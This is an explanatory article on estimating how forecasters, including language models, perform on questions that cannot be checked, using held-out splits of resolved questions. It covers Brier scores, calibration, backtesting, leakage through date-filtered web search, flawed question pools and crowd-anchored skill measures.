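# Held-out question splits that imitate the shift from checkable to uncheckable forecasting questions

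## Why answered questions are hidden to stand in for unanswerable ones

A forecasting question asks how likely an event is, and a forecaster (a person, a crowd or a language model) answers with a probability. Platforms such as Metaculus collect forecasts from the public. On prediction markets, traders bet on the outcome, and the price is treated as the crowd's probability. Once the outcome is known, anyone can compare it with the forecast, and comparisons over many questions build up a track record. But a track record covers only questions whose outcomes are known, and many of the questions on which people most want a reliable probability won't be resolved for decades, if ever.

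Held-out splits provide some evidence about forecasts on questions that nobody can check. An evaluator divides questions with known answers into a familiar part and a hidden part. The evaluator uses the familiar part to fit the forecaster, or only as a reference. The hidden questions resemble the uncheckable ones in some respect, such as being more recent, harder, further ahead, or on a subject that the familiar part leaves out. The evaluator scores the forecaster on both parts and uses the fall in performance from the familiar part to the hidden part, called the degradation, to estimate the fall on the uncheckable questions.

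### A bill and a policy

Forecasting questions range from checkable ones, such as whether a named bill will pass by the end of June, to uncheckable ones, such as whether a policy adopted this year will have left the country better off over the next fifty years.

The bill question can be scored. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines an event-forecasting task as including a resolution criterion and a resolution date. For the bill, these are the legislature's record and 30 June. On 1 July the outcome is known to be 1 or 0, so a forecaster who said 70% in March was off by either 0.3 or 0.7, and that error can go into a track record.

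Waiting fifty years would not settle the policy question. The record would show what happened in a country that adopted the policy, but answering the question also requires knowing what would have happened there without it. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) argue more generally that observers can rarely determine what a policy caused, so they can rarely check a forecast of its effects.

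Splitting the question into two conditional ones doesn't help much either. For example, a forecaster could predict COVID-19 deaths if the government imposes a mask mandate, and deaths if it does not. The difference between the two forecasts doesn't isolate the mandate's effect, because governments are most likely to impose mandates when an epidemic is bad. A forecaster who firmly believes that masks save lives may therefore be right to predict more deaths under a mandate. Someone would also have to decide what "better off" means.

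Once June is over, the question about the bill is a resolved question, because its answer is known and anyone can score a forecast of it. The policy question is a target question, which people care about but cannot score. The difference between resolved questions and target questions is the resolvable–unresolvable shift.

Hiding answered questions to stand in for unanswerable ones matters most when somebody plans to act on probabilities that nobody can score. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", a system without goals of its own that would give a probability for any answer to any question, including questions about causes that nobody has observed. It could also block another AI's action when the estimated probability of harm is too high. The safety of the scheme depends on that estimate, but nobody can score it after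 the action is blocked, because the harm can no longer happen.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. For example, a forecaster who gives 80% to five events and 20% to five others is calibrated if four of the first five happen and one of the other five does.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better. Eight of the ten forecasts above are off by 0.2 and contribute 0.04 each, while the other two are off by 0.8 and contribute 0.64 each. The total is 1.60, so the Brier score is 0.16. Two other forecasters' results on the same ten questions show how the measures can diverge.

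| Forecaster | Probability on the five questions where four events happened | Probability on the five where one happened | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 20% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Bold | 100% | 0% | No: only 80% of the "certain" events happened | 0.20 |
| Noncommittal | 50% | 50% | Yes: half of the ten happened | 0.25 |

The noncommittal forecaster is perfectly calibrated but useless. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give a sharper example in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, where one of a hundred cardinals is elected Pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the others. This forecaster looks badly calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true, but plainly knew more. The second forecaster's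 Brier score is only slightly better, at 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the first.

A forecaster cannot expect to improve a Brier score by shading the truth. Let an event have probability $q$ and let the forecaster report $p$. The expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The term $(p-q)^2$ is zero exactly when the forecaster reports $q$, and $q(1-q)$ does not depend on the report. Because $q(1-q)$ is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance, equally good forecasts can get very different Brier scores on two groups of questions. Any comparison between a familiar and a hidden part has to allow for this difference.

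Ten questions are also far too few to judge calibration, which takes hundreds of resolved questions. If a forecaster's "80%" events actually happen only 60% of the time, there is still about a one-in-three chance that at least four out of five of them will happen.

### Waiting for answers and going back for them

The cleanest test of a forecaster is a prospective evaluation, in which the forecaster answers questions that are still open and the evaluator scores the forecasts when the answers arrive. Paleka and colleagues call this the gold standard but point out that it can take months or years, which is too long for anyone trying to compare this month's models. Waiting is impractical for any evaluator when a question has a fifty-year horizon.

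In a backtest, the evaluator instead picks a past date, limits the forecaster to what someone could have known by then, asks about events between that date and the present, and scores the answers immediately. *Hindcast* (2026), a recent backtesting protocol, takes resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket and holds fixed the information that a model could have retrieved at the chosen date. It then compares the model's forecast with the market price at that moment, which serves as a human benchmark.

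A backtest is nearly impossible with people because they remember what happened. It looks feasible with language models because their training data ends at some point. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data is said to contain nothing. If the vote on the bill took place after the cutoff, the model has to forecast it, whereas a good score on an earlier vote may only show that the model remembers the result.

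A model's published training cutoff doesn't reliably mark the end of its knowledge. Developers state the date to warn users about stale answers, and it may cover only the main training run and not the later rounds that use human feedback. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they asked when President Biden met President Xi in 2023, it reported no such meeting. When they told the model in its instructions that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They do not claim this as proof, because the press had discussed a possible visit in October and the model could have guessed. They use the model's release date as a firm upper bound, unless the standing instructions that come with the model change later. An unreliable cutoff is one of several sources of leakage in a backtest, meaning any route by which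 the outcome of a supposedly hidden question reaches the forecaster.

In a backtest, all the answers are already known, so the evaluator can choose which questions to treat as familiar and which to hide, and can later split them again on a different principle.

### Five differences between the bill and the policy

The shift from questions like the bill to questions like the policy bundles together five differences.

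One difference is that the answers to unanswerable questions, such as what state the country will be in fifty years from now, cannot appear in the model's training data. A split by date imitates this by putting questions that resolved before the model's knowledge cutoff in the familiar part and questions that resolved after it in the hidden part. If the model does much better on the questions from before the cutoff, some of that performance was probably recall, which will not help with the target questions.

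Unanswerable questions may also cover subjects unfamiliar to the forecaster. Resolved questions cluster in subjects that interest question writers or where a database makes questions easy to produce. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown by subject of ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters. Of its 6,402 questions, 3,353 fall under security and defence, nearly all of them generated from one database of armed conflicts, while health and biology has 297 and environment and energy 98. A forecaster tuned on such a pool may have learned patterns particular to conflict statistics. A leave-one-domain-out split imitates this change of subject by fitting the forecaster on all subject areas but one, testing it on the one left out, and repeating for each area.

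Some resolved questions are also much easier than unanswerable ones. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a common type that asks whether a large institution will do something it has announced within three months. The answer is almost always no, because large institutions are slow, and a forecaster who has learned this pattern will do well on all such questions. Questions about the long-run effects of a policy have no comparable shortcut, and the evidence on them is thin and hard to separate from everything else that happened to the country. To imitate this difference, an evaluator ranks resolved questions by a measure of difficulty, such as how close the crowd forecast was to 50%, and hides the hard ones.

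Unanswerable questions also have longer lead times, meaning more time between the forecast and the question's resolution. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) notes that questions that resolve soon are often of doubtful relevance, while the most policy-relevant ones may take decades. A split by forecast horizon puts questions with short lead times in the familiar part and those with the longest available lead times in the hidden part. In practice, the hidden questions tend to have lead times of months or a few years, which are used to represent lead times of fifty years.

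Lead time is easy to confuse with staleness, the interval between a model's knowledge cutoff and the day it makes the forecast. A model two years out of date has high staleness but a short lead time when it forecasts tomorrow's vote, and the reverse is true of a model trained last week that forecasts the year 2076. Moving questions further past the cutoff often increases both, unless the evaluator controls for one.

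The remaining difference is that the target question has no clear resolution procedure. No split imitates this, because the evaluator can only score hidden questions that have answers, and a resolution procedure produced each of those answers. A question writer can try to supply a procedure, but this tends to change the question. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor, ambiguous question, and suggests a clearer one about the country's score in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. The clearer question will resolve, but it may not measure collapse.

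Questions whose resolution was doubtful make a poor hidden set because their answers are unreliable, even though they come closer to lacking a resolution procedure. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* gives the example of whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its list under a particular order by the end of 2025. The question is precise, but the AI agents assigned to resolve it got it wrong, because finding no report of an event on the web does not show that the event didn't happen. If a forecaster did worse on a hidden set of such questions, nobody could tell how much of the drop came from the forecaster's mistakes and how much from the resolver's.

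Some of the questions people want a system like Scientist AI to answer have answers that can't be checked. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the organisation developing the proposal, describes a dataset that records a contested claim only as a fact about who said what. Whether the claim is true remains a latent variable, an unobserved quantity the system must infer. The system can give the claim a probability, but in many cases there is no date when anyone will announce the answer.

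Other methods can be applied to unanswerable questions, but they have limitations. Reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, rewards forecasters for predicting the median forecast of a separate group of skilled forecasters, so it needs no outcome. The evidence for it comes from an experiment in which forecasters rewarded this way were as accurate as those rewarded with a standard scoring rule, and more accurate than a control group with neither incentive. That experiment used questions that did resolve, so applying its result to policy effects requires assuming, as a held-out split does, that what works on answerable questions also works on unanswerable ones. Another method checks whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether language models obey the law of total probability, by which the probability of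 an event must equal the average of its probabilities under each possible hidden cause, weighted by how likely each cause is. If a forecaster's probabilities break this law, at least one of them must be wrong, but probabilities that obey it can still be wrong.

### The inference behind every split

All held-out splits rest on one inference, whatever principle the evaluator uses to choose the hidden questions. Write $S$ for a forecaster's average Brier score on a group of questions, adjusted for how hard the group is. The evaluator can compute

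$$D_{\text{hidden}} = S_{\text{hidden}} - S_{\text{familiar}},$$

and wants

$$D_{\text{target}} = S_{\text{target}} - S_{\text{familiar}}.$$

The inference is that $D_{\text{hidden}}$ predicts $D_{\text{target}}$. Fidelity is the name for how closely the two match.

The careful forecaster with a Brier score of 0.16 might do worse on ten hidden questions, again giving 80% to five events and 20% to five. If three of the events at 80% happen and two of those at 20%, the Brier score is 0.28, which is 0.12 worse than before and worse than saying 50% every time. If the inference holds, and the pattern survives on far more than ten questions, this forecaster's "80%" about the fifty-year policy should be read as roughly 60%.

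The inference also assumes that $S_{\text{target}}$ exists. For the policy, it plausibly does once someone has defined "better off", because there is then a fact about what the policy caused and the forecast has a definite error, even though nobody can check either. The question about collapse is so vague that it may have no correct answer until someone sharpens the wording. In that case, there is no degradation for a split to predict.

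## Building a pool of resolved questions that does not give the answers away

Every split divides the same pool of resolved questions, so a fault in the pool distorts every estimate of degradation. The most damaging fault is leakage, which gives the forecaster access to the outcomes of some questions. If outcomes leak more often for familiar questions than for hidden ones, the forecaster seems to get worse on the hidden questions even when its skill hasn't changed. If they leak more often for hidden questions, the leakage hides a real decline.

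An evaluator can assemble the pool in five steps:

1. Collect questions that people asked before anyone knew the outcome, along with their resolution criteria and deadlines.
2. Fix an as-of date for each question, which is the past date from which the forecaster has to look ahead.
3. Keep a question only if, by the evaluation date (the day on which the evaluator draws up the pool), someone could have verified every answer the question might have had.
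4. Freeze the evidence, by storing what a forecaster could have read on the as-of date and letting the forecaster read nothing else.
5. Record the crowd forecast as it stood on the as-of date.

The as-of date has to fall after the model's knowledge cutoff so that the model can't recall the answer. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) checks this separately for each pair of model and question, so a question too old for a new model stays usable for an older one.

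The evaluator should not set the as-of date by counting back from the day a question resolved. Suppose a hundred questions ask whether various ministers will resign before 31 December, and each as-of date is the day before the question resolved. A minister who resigns on 14 June gets an as-of date of 13 June, while every minister who stays gets 30 December. A forecaster who notices the pattern can answer nearly all the questions from the date alone. Ma and colleagues count back one day from the recorded resolution date, and *Hindcast* counts back one day from the market's close. This is harmless when everyone knows the resolution day in advance, as with an election, but it can reveal the answer when a question can close early. A one-day margin can also be too short. One of the 300 questions in *OracleProto* concerned a race in Monaco, and a report of the race was dated the last day the forecaster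 could search.

### Questions that could only have one answer

A resolved question can give away its answer if only one answer could have been verified by the time of the test. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage and illustrate it with the question of whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, which someone could sensibly have asked in 2021. She died in 2022, so an evaluator in 2025 knows that the answer is "no". But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 can infer the answer without considering her health, because nobody could have verified a "yes" by then. The question became usable in April 2026, when her hundredth birthday would have passed.

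Paleka and colleagues found such questions in two earlier datasets. Danny Halawi and colleagues collected questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, and at least 3.8% of these had resolved early. One was "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", which could have resolved by 2024 only if the answer was "yes". In PROPHET, a 2025 benchmark of questions that resolved by August 2024, at least 10% were trivial to forecast for the same reason. These figures don't measure how much any model gained from the flawed questions, and Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that the flaws inflated anyone's published results.

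In such a pool, questions with distant deadlines nearly always resolve yes, and a forecaster can pick up this pattern without reasoning about the test. If an evaluator adjusts a forecaster's probabilities to fit the familiar part of the pool, the adjustment will therefore raise its forecasts on questions with distant deadlines.

The effect on a calibration test can be large. Suppose that a thousand questions each ask whether something will happen within 12 years, and each event has a 30% chance of happening, at a constant rate. The share that has happened after $t$ years is

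$$1 - 0.7^{t/12},$$

which is 8.5% after three years. So about 85 questions have resolved, all of them "yes", because no question can resolve "no" until its 12 years are up. A perfect forecaster gave all of them 30%, and now looks badly wrong. A reckless forecaster who gave everything 95% looks excellent.

| Forecast on every question | Brier score on the 85 questions resolved after 3 years | Brier score on all 1,000 after 12 years |
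|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.63 |

The third step of the procedure, which Paleka and colleagues recommend, fixes this by admitting a question only if the evaluator could have verified every possible resolution. After three years, none of the thousand questions qualifies. The test has to use the deadline, not the date of resolution, because an evaluator who waited the full 12 years and then threw out every question that had resolved early would be left with 700 questions, all "no".

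An evaluator who can't wait could ask about the same events with a shorter deadline. The perfect forecaster would give each event an 8.5% chance of happening within three years, all thousand questions would qualify, and the Brier score would be about 0.08. But that score doesn't measure accuracy over the other nine years. The rule therefore removes the questions with the longest lead times, which are the most like the target questions in that respect. For example, a platform that has existed for ten years has no usable question with a 12-year deadline.

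### Questions written afterwards from the news

Forecasting platforms supply fewer good questions than their size suggests. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, more than half of the questions that resolved in each month of late 2024 had fewer than 12 forecasters, according to Paleka and colleagues. Many of these questions are personal, such as whether the writer will lift weights today. Evaluators often drop questions with few forecasters, but this also removes sensible questions that resolved too quickly to attract many.

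One way to get more questions is to have a language model write them from news reports. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025) did this in *Are LLMs Prescient?* to build a benchmark called Daily Oracle, on which they reported that models' accuracy declines over time. They took six articles for each day from January 2020 to December 2024. GPT-4 or GPT-4o wrote two true-or-false questions and two multiple-choice questions from each article that reported a new event, and the article's publication date became the resolution date. To balance the true-or-false questions, they told the model to write one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". Another model then gave each question up to two points on each of seven principles, such as whether the answer was unavailable before publication. The benchmark kept questions with at least 13 of the 14 points, which left 16,783 true-or-false and 14,727 multiple-choice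 questions.

The weakness of this method is that journalists mostly write about things that happened. One Daily Oracle question is whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Anyone asked this in October would have put the chance far below 1% and scored very badly, because the answer is "yes". A forecaster who has worked out that the questions come from news stories will do much better by answering "yes", without knowing anything about Detroit.

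Paleka and colleagues tested how much such shortcuts help by training a weak classifier, a small language model from 2021, on some of the questions and testing it on later ones. It had no documents to read and could not have known about any of the events. In their main text, they report accuracy above 80% on Daily Oracle's binary questions, where guessing gets 50%. In their appendix, they report up to 80% on the four-choice questions, where guessing gets 25%. It is unclear which set the number describes, but either result is far above chance. The same kind of classifier got only 55% on questions from Metaculus and 59% on questions from Manifold. They also estimate that over 90% of Daily Oracle's questions are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, though they call this judgement "inherently subjective".

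Dai and colleagues checked their filter against people. Four annotators rated 60 questions on the same seven principles, and the model's decisions to keep or reject a question matched their consensus 85% of the time. But the annotators agreed only modestly with one another, with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). None of the seven principles covers whether anyone would have thought of the question beforehand.

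Writing a similar question with the opposite answer for each real event partly fixes this, because a forecaster can no longer gain by always saying "yes". But the questions are still oddly specific, and their wording can point to the answer. For example, one Daily Oracle question asks whether the key prosecution witness in a New York trial will be someone other than Michael Cohen. Nobody would phrase it that way without having Cohen in mind, and the answer is "no". Paleka and colleagues rebuilt the pipeline with better models and prompts, which helped, but the classifier still got 55% on four-choice questions.

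Rewording also can't add questions that the news never prompts. If a company shuts down early in 2025, reporters stop covering it, and a question writer who works from the news will never ask about its third-quarter revenue that year. That question would have been reasonable in 2024, and the correct answer would have been zero.

An evaluator can also bias a pool of genuine questions by using their outcomes to select them. *Hindcast* began with 3,427 Polymarket markets that had resolved "yes" or "no", 83% of them "no". A language model rated how well older Reddit posts supported the correct outcome, and the evaluators kept only markets with strong evidence. This filter probably favours events that people expected. The evaluators then picked roughly equal numbers of "yes" and "no" markets, which left 216.

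Balancing the numbers of "yes" and "no" answers stops a forecaster from doing well by always saying "no", but it makes the pool a poor test of calibration. To balance a pool that is 83% "no", an evaluator has to discard about four in five of the "no" questions. Of the remaining questions to which a perfect forecaster would assign 50%, about 83% will have the answer "yes".

Tao, Li and Fan (2026) chose the questions for *ForecastGym* while the markets were still open. They took markets due to close in 2 to 14 days and priced between 10% and 90%, removed questions with vague rules, and kept at most one question per real-world event. These filters use only information that was public at the time, so they can't give away an outcome.

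### What a date filter lets through

Many language-model forecasters search the web before answering. In a backtest, the evaluator usually sets the search engine to return only pages from before the as-of date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, audited this practice on resolved Metaculus questions. They fetched about a hundred pages per question using Google's and DuckDuckGo's date filters. A language model rated how much each page revealed about events after the question opened.

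| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 393 | 389 |
| Pages fetched | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with information from after the cutoff | 33% | 35% |
| Questions where at least one page had major leakage | 71% | 81% |
| Questions where at least one page directly revealed the answer | 41% | 55% |

Some pages change after publication. For a question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, Google returned a missile database that first appeared in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose sidebar linked to news of a launch in December 2023. Other pages have the wrong date, such as one marked as last updated in 2020 that mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Omissions are the hardest leaks to filter. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024, one result was a timeline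 of the conflict up to 2025 that listed no war. A reader could infer the answer from the timeline as a whole, though no single sentence contained it.

El Lahib and colleagues tested how much leaks help a forecaster by running the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on 93 questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.24 with leak-free pages, no better than with no pages, and about 0.11 with pages that contained major leaks. All 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, so the average gain across a whole pool would be smaller. The rates in the table are for a forecaster who reads all hundred pages, and most read far fewer. The same model rated the leaks and made the forecasts, although its ratings matched human ratings on 76% of a sample of 134 pages.

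Older questions also leak more. About 46% of pages from Google leaked for questions that opened in 2021 or 2022, against 27% for questions from 2025, probably because older pages have had more time to pick up later news. If an evaluator puts older questions in the familiar part and newer ones in the hidden part, search leakage alone will make the forecaster look worse on the hidden part.

Tao and colleagues found a similar problem with commercial search services for AI agents. They recorded search results while 60 questions were open, then ran the same searches with date filters after the questions had resolved. Depending on the service, the later results effectively revealed the outcome for 43% to 92% of the questions. The same check flagged 10% of the questions when applied to the original results, mostly because of false alarms or facts that were already public. Date filters also discard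 good evidence, because only 36.8% of the documents Tao and colleagues collected had a date.

Some evaluators use another language model to read each search result and remove any that contain later information. Ma and colleagues found that four models scored 12.65 to 16.35 points higher, out of 100, with date filters alone than with date filters plus this kind of check. Part of that gap comes from lost legitimate evidence, because the check kept only 40% to 43% of the results and removed harmless items such as schedules of future events. In a separate audit of results that had passed the check, 1.37% still contained later information. If these leaks were spread evenly, a forecaster who reads eight such results per question would see a leak on about one question in ten.

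*Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reports a similar rate of 1.5% for a system that uses a date filter, a checking model, date limits on its data tools and a block on sites that might show the outcome. The checking model sometimes rejected harmless pages, such as one on the usual June weather in Dijon, because it wrongly treated the mention of June 2025 as later information. Removing a page that does leak can also make the forecaster look better than it is. Paleka and colleagues point out that an earlier version of the page may have pointed to the wrong answer, and a forecaster at the time would have read it.

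### Freezing the evidence

Storing the evidence itself is the more reliable remedy. El Lahib and colleagues recommend frozen snapshots of the web, though they did not test them. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, reports a small test of its search tool on 150 resolved Polymarket questions. With snapshots, the model's forecasts scored about the same as the market price on the as-of date. With only a date filter, the model beat the market by 0.052 in Brier score. A large win over the market in a backtest more often comes from leakage than from skill.

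Evaluators have frozen evidence in different ways. *Hindcast* searches an archive of about 18 million Reddit posts and comments, captured when people posted them. An evaluator can choose any as-of date within the archive's two years, but the forecaster can read only what Reddit users discussed. Tao and colleagues ran searches on open questions every two days and stored what four search services returned. This captures the wider web, but only for questions that someone was already tracking.

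A snapshot of old pages can still leak later information through the order in which a search engine ranks them. When Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, they got pages about American politics, although the date meant little in politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. *OWE-Bench* found that its snapshots slightly favoured papers and software that became prominent after the as-of date, about as much as live search did. *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System* (2026) describes a related leak in search systems that learn from their users, where the record of later searches affects the results even if the documents are frozen. A simple keyword search avoids both problems but usually finds worse evidence. Storing the results in their original order, as Tao and colleagues did, avoids them without changing the search engine.

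Snapshots have their own drawbacks. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) points out that a small frozen collection does not match the web that a deployed forecaster would search. Results also depend heavily on the search service. In Tao and colleagues' data, four in five web addresses came from only one of the four services. Switching services changed the Brier score of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 gap between the best and worst of the four models compared. An evaluator should therefore use the same kind of snapshot for the familiar and hidden parts, because a change of search service could otherwise be mistaken for degradation.

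Capturing evidence live also means waiting for questions to resolve, which backtests avoid. Tao and colleagues kept the wait short by using questions that closed within two weeks. The pools whose evidence is least likely to leak the answers therefore tend to have the shortest lead times.

### Copying the crowd

A forecaster can also do well by repeating what people have already predicted. Paleka and colleagues mention a Manifold question about whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their bets since May 2023, so their forecasts could have been in a model's training data or search results, which would make comparing the model with the crowd circular.

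A system can score well by copying the crowd forecast. Murphy evaluated forecasts on 200 market questions using a version of the Brier score in which higher is better and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 50. Submitting the crowd forecast unchanged scored 81.5. His full system, which also saw the crowd forecast, scored 83.8, and the difference was not statistically significant.

A forecaster that copies crowd forecasts can look equally good on the familiar and hidden parts of a split if both have them. The split would then show little degradation, although the forecaster might do badly on a target question with no crowd forecast to copy. Tao and colleagues hid any search result that showed the question's own market price. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving the forecaster the crowd forecast and measuring how much the forecaster improves on it. Hiding the price suits an evaluator who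 cares about target questions with no crowd forecast, although it can't remove predictions the model learned in training.

Whichever approach the evaluator takes, the recorded crowd forecast should come from the as-of date, because crowds learn more as the event approaches. In Tao and colleagues' pool, market prices had a Brier score of 0.215 when collection began and 0.176 at the last snapshot before the event. Comparing an early forecast with the later price would make the forecast look worse than it was. The crowd forecast also measures each question's difficulty independently of the model under test. Zhang and Stadie (2026) use it this way in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* when they compare a model's scores on questions from different periods.

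## Measuring how much worse a forecaster does on the hidden part

Even with a clean pool, subtracting the model's average Brier score on the familiar part from its score on the hidden part can get the direction of the change wrong. Suppose half of the events in the familiar part happened, and the model scored 0.15. In the hidden part, only one event in five happened, and the model scored 0.12. Based on the raw scores, the model appears to have improved.

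But the hidden questions were easier to score well on. Imagine a forecaster who knows nothing except how often events in each part happened, and who gives every question that same probability. This forecaster would score 0.25 on the familiar part and 0.16 on the hidden part. Evaluators call such a benchmark a reference forecast, and the skill score is the share of the reference's error that the model removes:

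$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{S_{\text{model}}}{S_{\text{reference}}}$$

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the reference, and a negative value is worse.

| | Familiar part | Hidden part |
|---|---|---|
| Share of events that happened | 50% | 20% |
| Brier score of the reference | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Brier score of the model | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Model's lead over the reference | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Skill score | 0.40 | 0.25 |

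The raw score improved by 0.03 while skill fell by 0.15. The model's lead over the reference shrank by 0.06, of which 0.024 comes from the model's lost skill and 0.036 from the change of questions. The hidden part had less error to remove, so even a model that kept its skill of 0.40 would have led by only 0.064. The skill score avoids this problem but becomes erratic when events are rare. If 2% of events happen, the reference scores about 0.02, and a few surprises can change the skill score a lot.

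The reference has to change with the questions. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25 on any set, so against that reference the model's skill would rise from 0.40 to 0.52. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, use this fixed reference to explain results from ForecastBench. They report that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, capture 68% of the possible improvement on 0.25, against 60% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The fixed reference is reasonable there because they had already adjusted the scores for difficulty, but it would not fix a comparison of raw scores. Neither would the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. In the example, it would rise from 61% to 65%.

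In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) put 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions to six models that could not search the web, and calculated a separate reference score for each period. On questions that resolved from the end of June 2025, the smallest model, Qwen 7B, scored 0.234, which is better than always saying 50% but worse than the reference's 0.216. Four of Anthropic's Claude models beat the reference by only 0.024 to 0.033. The reference is a little harsh as a test because it uses a frequency that nobody knew until the questions had resolved.

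### Using the crowd as the reference

How often events happen is a crude guide to difficulty. Half of a set of coin tosses will come up heads, and half of a set of elections may go to the incumbent, but polls can make most of the elections easy to call. A crowd forecast picks up this difference. The crowd-anchored score is the crowd's Brier score minus the model's on the same questions:

$$C = S_{\text{crowd}} - S_{\text{model}}$$

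The crowd-anchored score is positive when the model beats the crowd and zero when the model copies it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, applies the idea to 423,396 market forecasts on ForecastBench. The ForecastBench leaderboard uses the same difference with the sign reversed. On 57 resolved questions, the superforecasters' median had a Brier score of 0.083 and the market price had 0.100, so the superforecasters' crowd-anchored score was 0.017.

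The crowd is harder to beat on some questions than on others. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* that several models beat the market when both forecast well in advance, but the market did better close to resolution because traders reacted faster to news. A hidden part with shorter lead times could therefore lower a model's crowd-anchored score even if the model forecast just as well.

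Differences in difficulty can also distort the comparison. Dominus estimates that when the market's Brier score rises by 0.06, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.04. If the market's score were 0.06 higher on the hidden questions, the average crowd-anchored score would therefore be about 0.02 better there without any improvement in forecasting. Some of this is luck, because a surprising outcome makes the market's forecast look bad. But Dominus found a similar pattern after sorting questions by price alone, which doesn't depend on the outcome. The average forecaster's score relative to the market was 0.035 better where the price was least certain than where it was most certain. Among the 90 strongest forecasters, the difference was only 0.013. An evaluator can allow for this by reweighting the familiar questions to have the same spread of crowd prices as the hidden ones.

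The questions that ForecastBench generates from databases have no crowd forecast, so Bastani and colleagues estimate each question's difficulty and each forecaster's ability together, from everybody's scores. This works only if enough forecasters answered questions in both groups. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters answered no questions in common, so they can be compared only through a chain of other models that shared questions with one or the other.

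### Separating lost calibration from lost knowledge

A fall in skill can have two very different causes. The model may still tell likely events from unlikely ones but attach the wrong probabilities to them, or it may no longer be able to tell them apart. Allan Murphy, writing in the *Journal of Applied Meteorology* in 1973, split the Brier score into three terms that separate these causes. (He is not the Murphy whose forecasting system came up in connection with copying the crowd.)

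Sort the $N$ questions into groups that received the same forecast. Group $k$ has $n_k$ questions with forecast $f_k$, and a share $o_k$ of its events happened. Let $\bar{o}$ be the share that happened overall. Then

$$S = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

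Reliability is the average squared gap between the forecasts in each group and how often that group's events happened, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much the groups differ in how often their events happened, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and equals the score of the constant reference. The skill score against that reference is therefore resolution minus reliability, divided by uncertainty.

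The forecasters who each answered ten questions show how the terms move.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful (80% and 20%), familiar questions | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Bold (100% and 0%), same questions | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Noncommittal (always 50%), same questions | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Careful, hidden questions | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

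The bold forecaster separated the events as well as the careful one, but its probabilities were too extreme. Changing every 100% to 80% and every 0% to 20% would close the gap. No relabelling would make the careful forecaster do well on the hidden questions, because events given 80% happened only slightly more often than events given 20%.

An evaluator can therefore compare reliability on the two parts to see whether calibration got worse, and resolution to see whether the forecaster knew less. The model in the first example had a skill of 0.25 on the hidden part, where uncertainty was 0.16. It could have had perfect reliability and a resolution of 0.04, for instance by giving 40% to half the questions and 0% to the rest and being right about both frequencies. It could also have had a resolution of 0.10 and a reliability of 0.06, in which case correcting its probabilities could halve its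 Brier score to 0.06.

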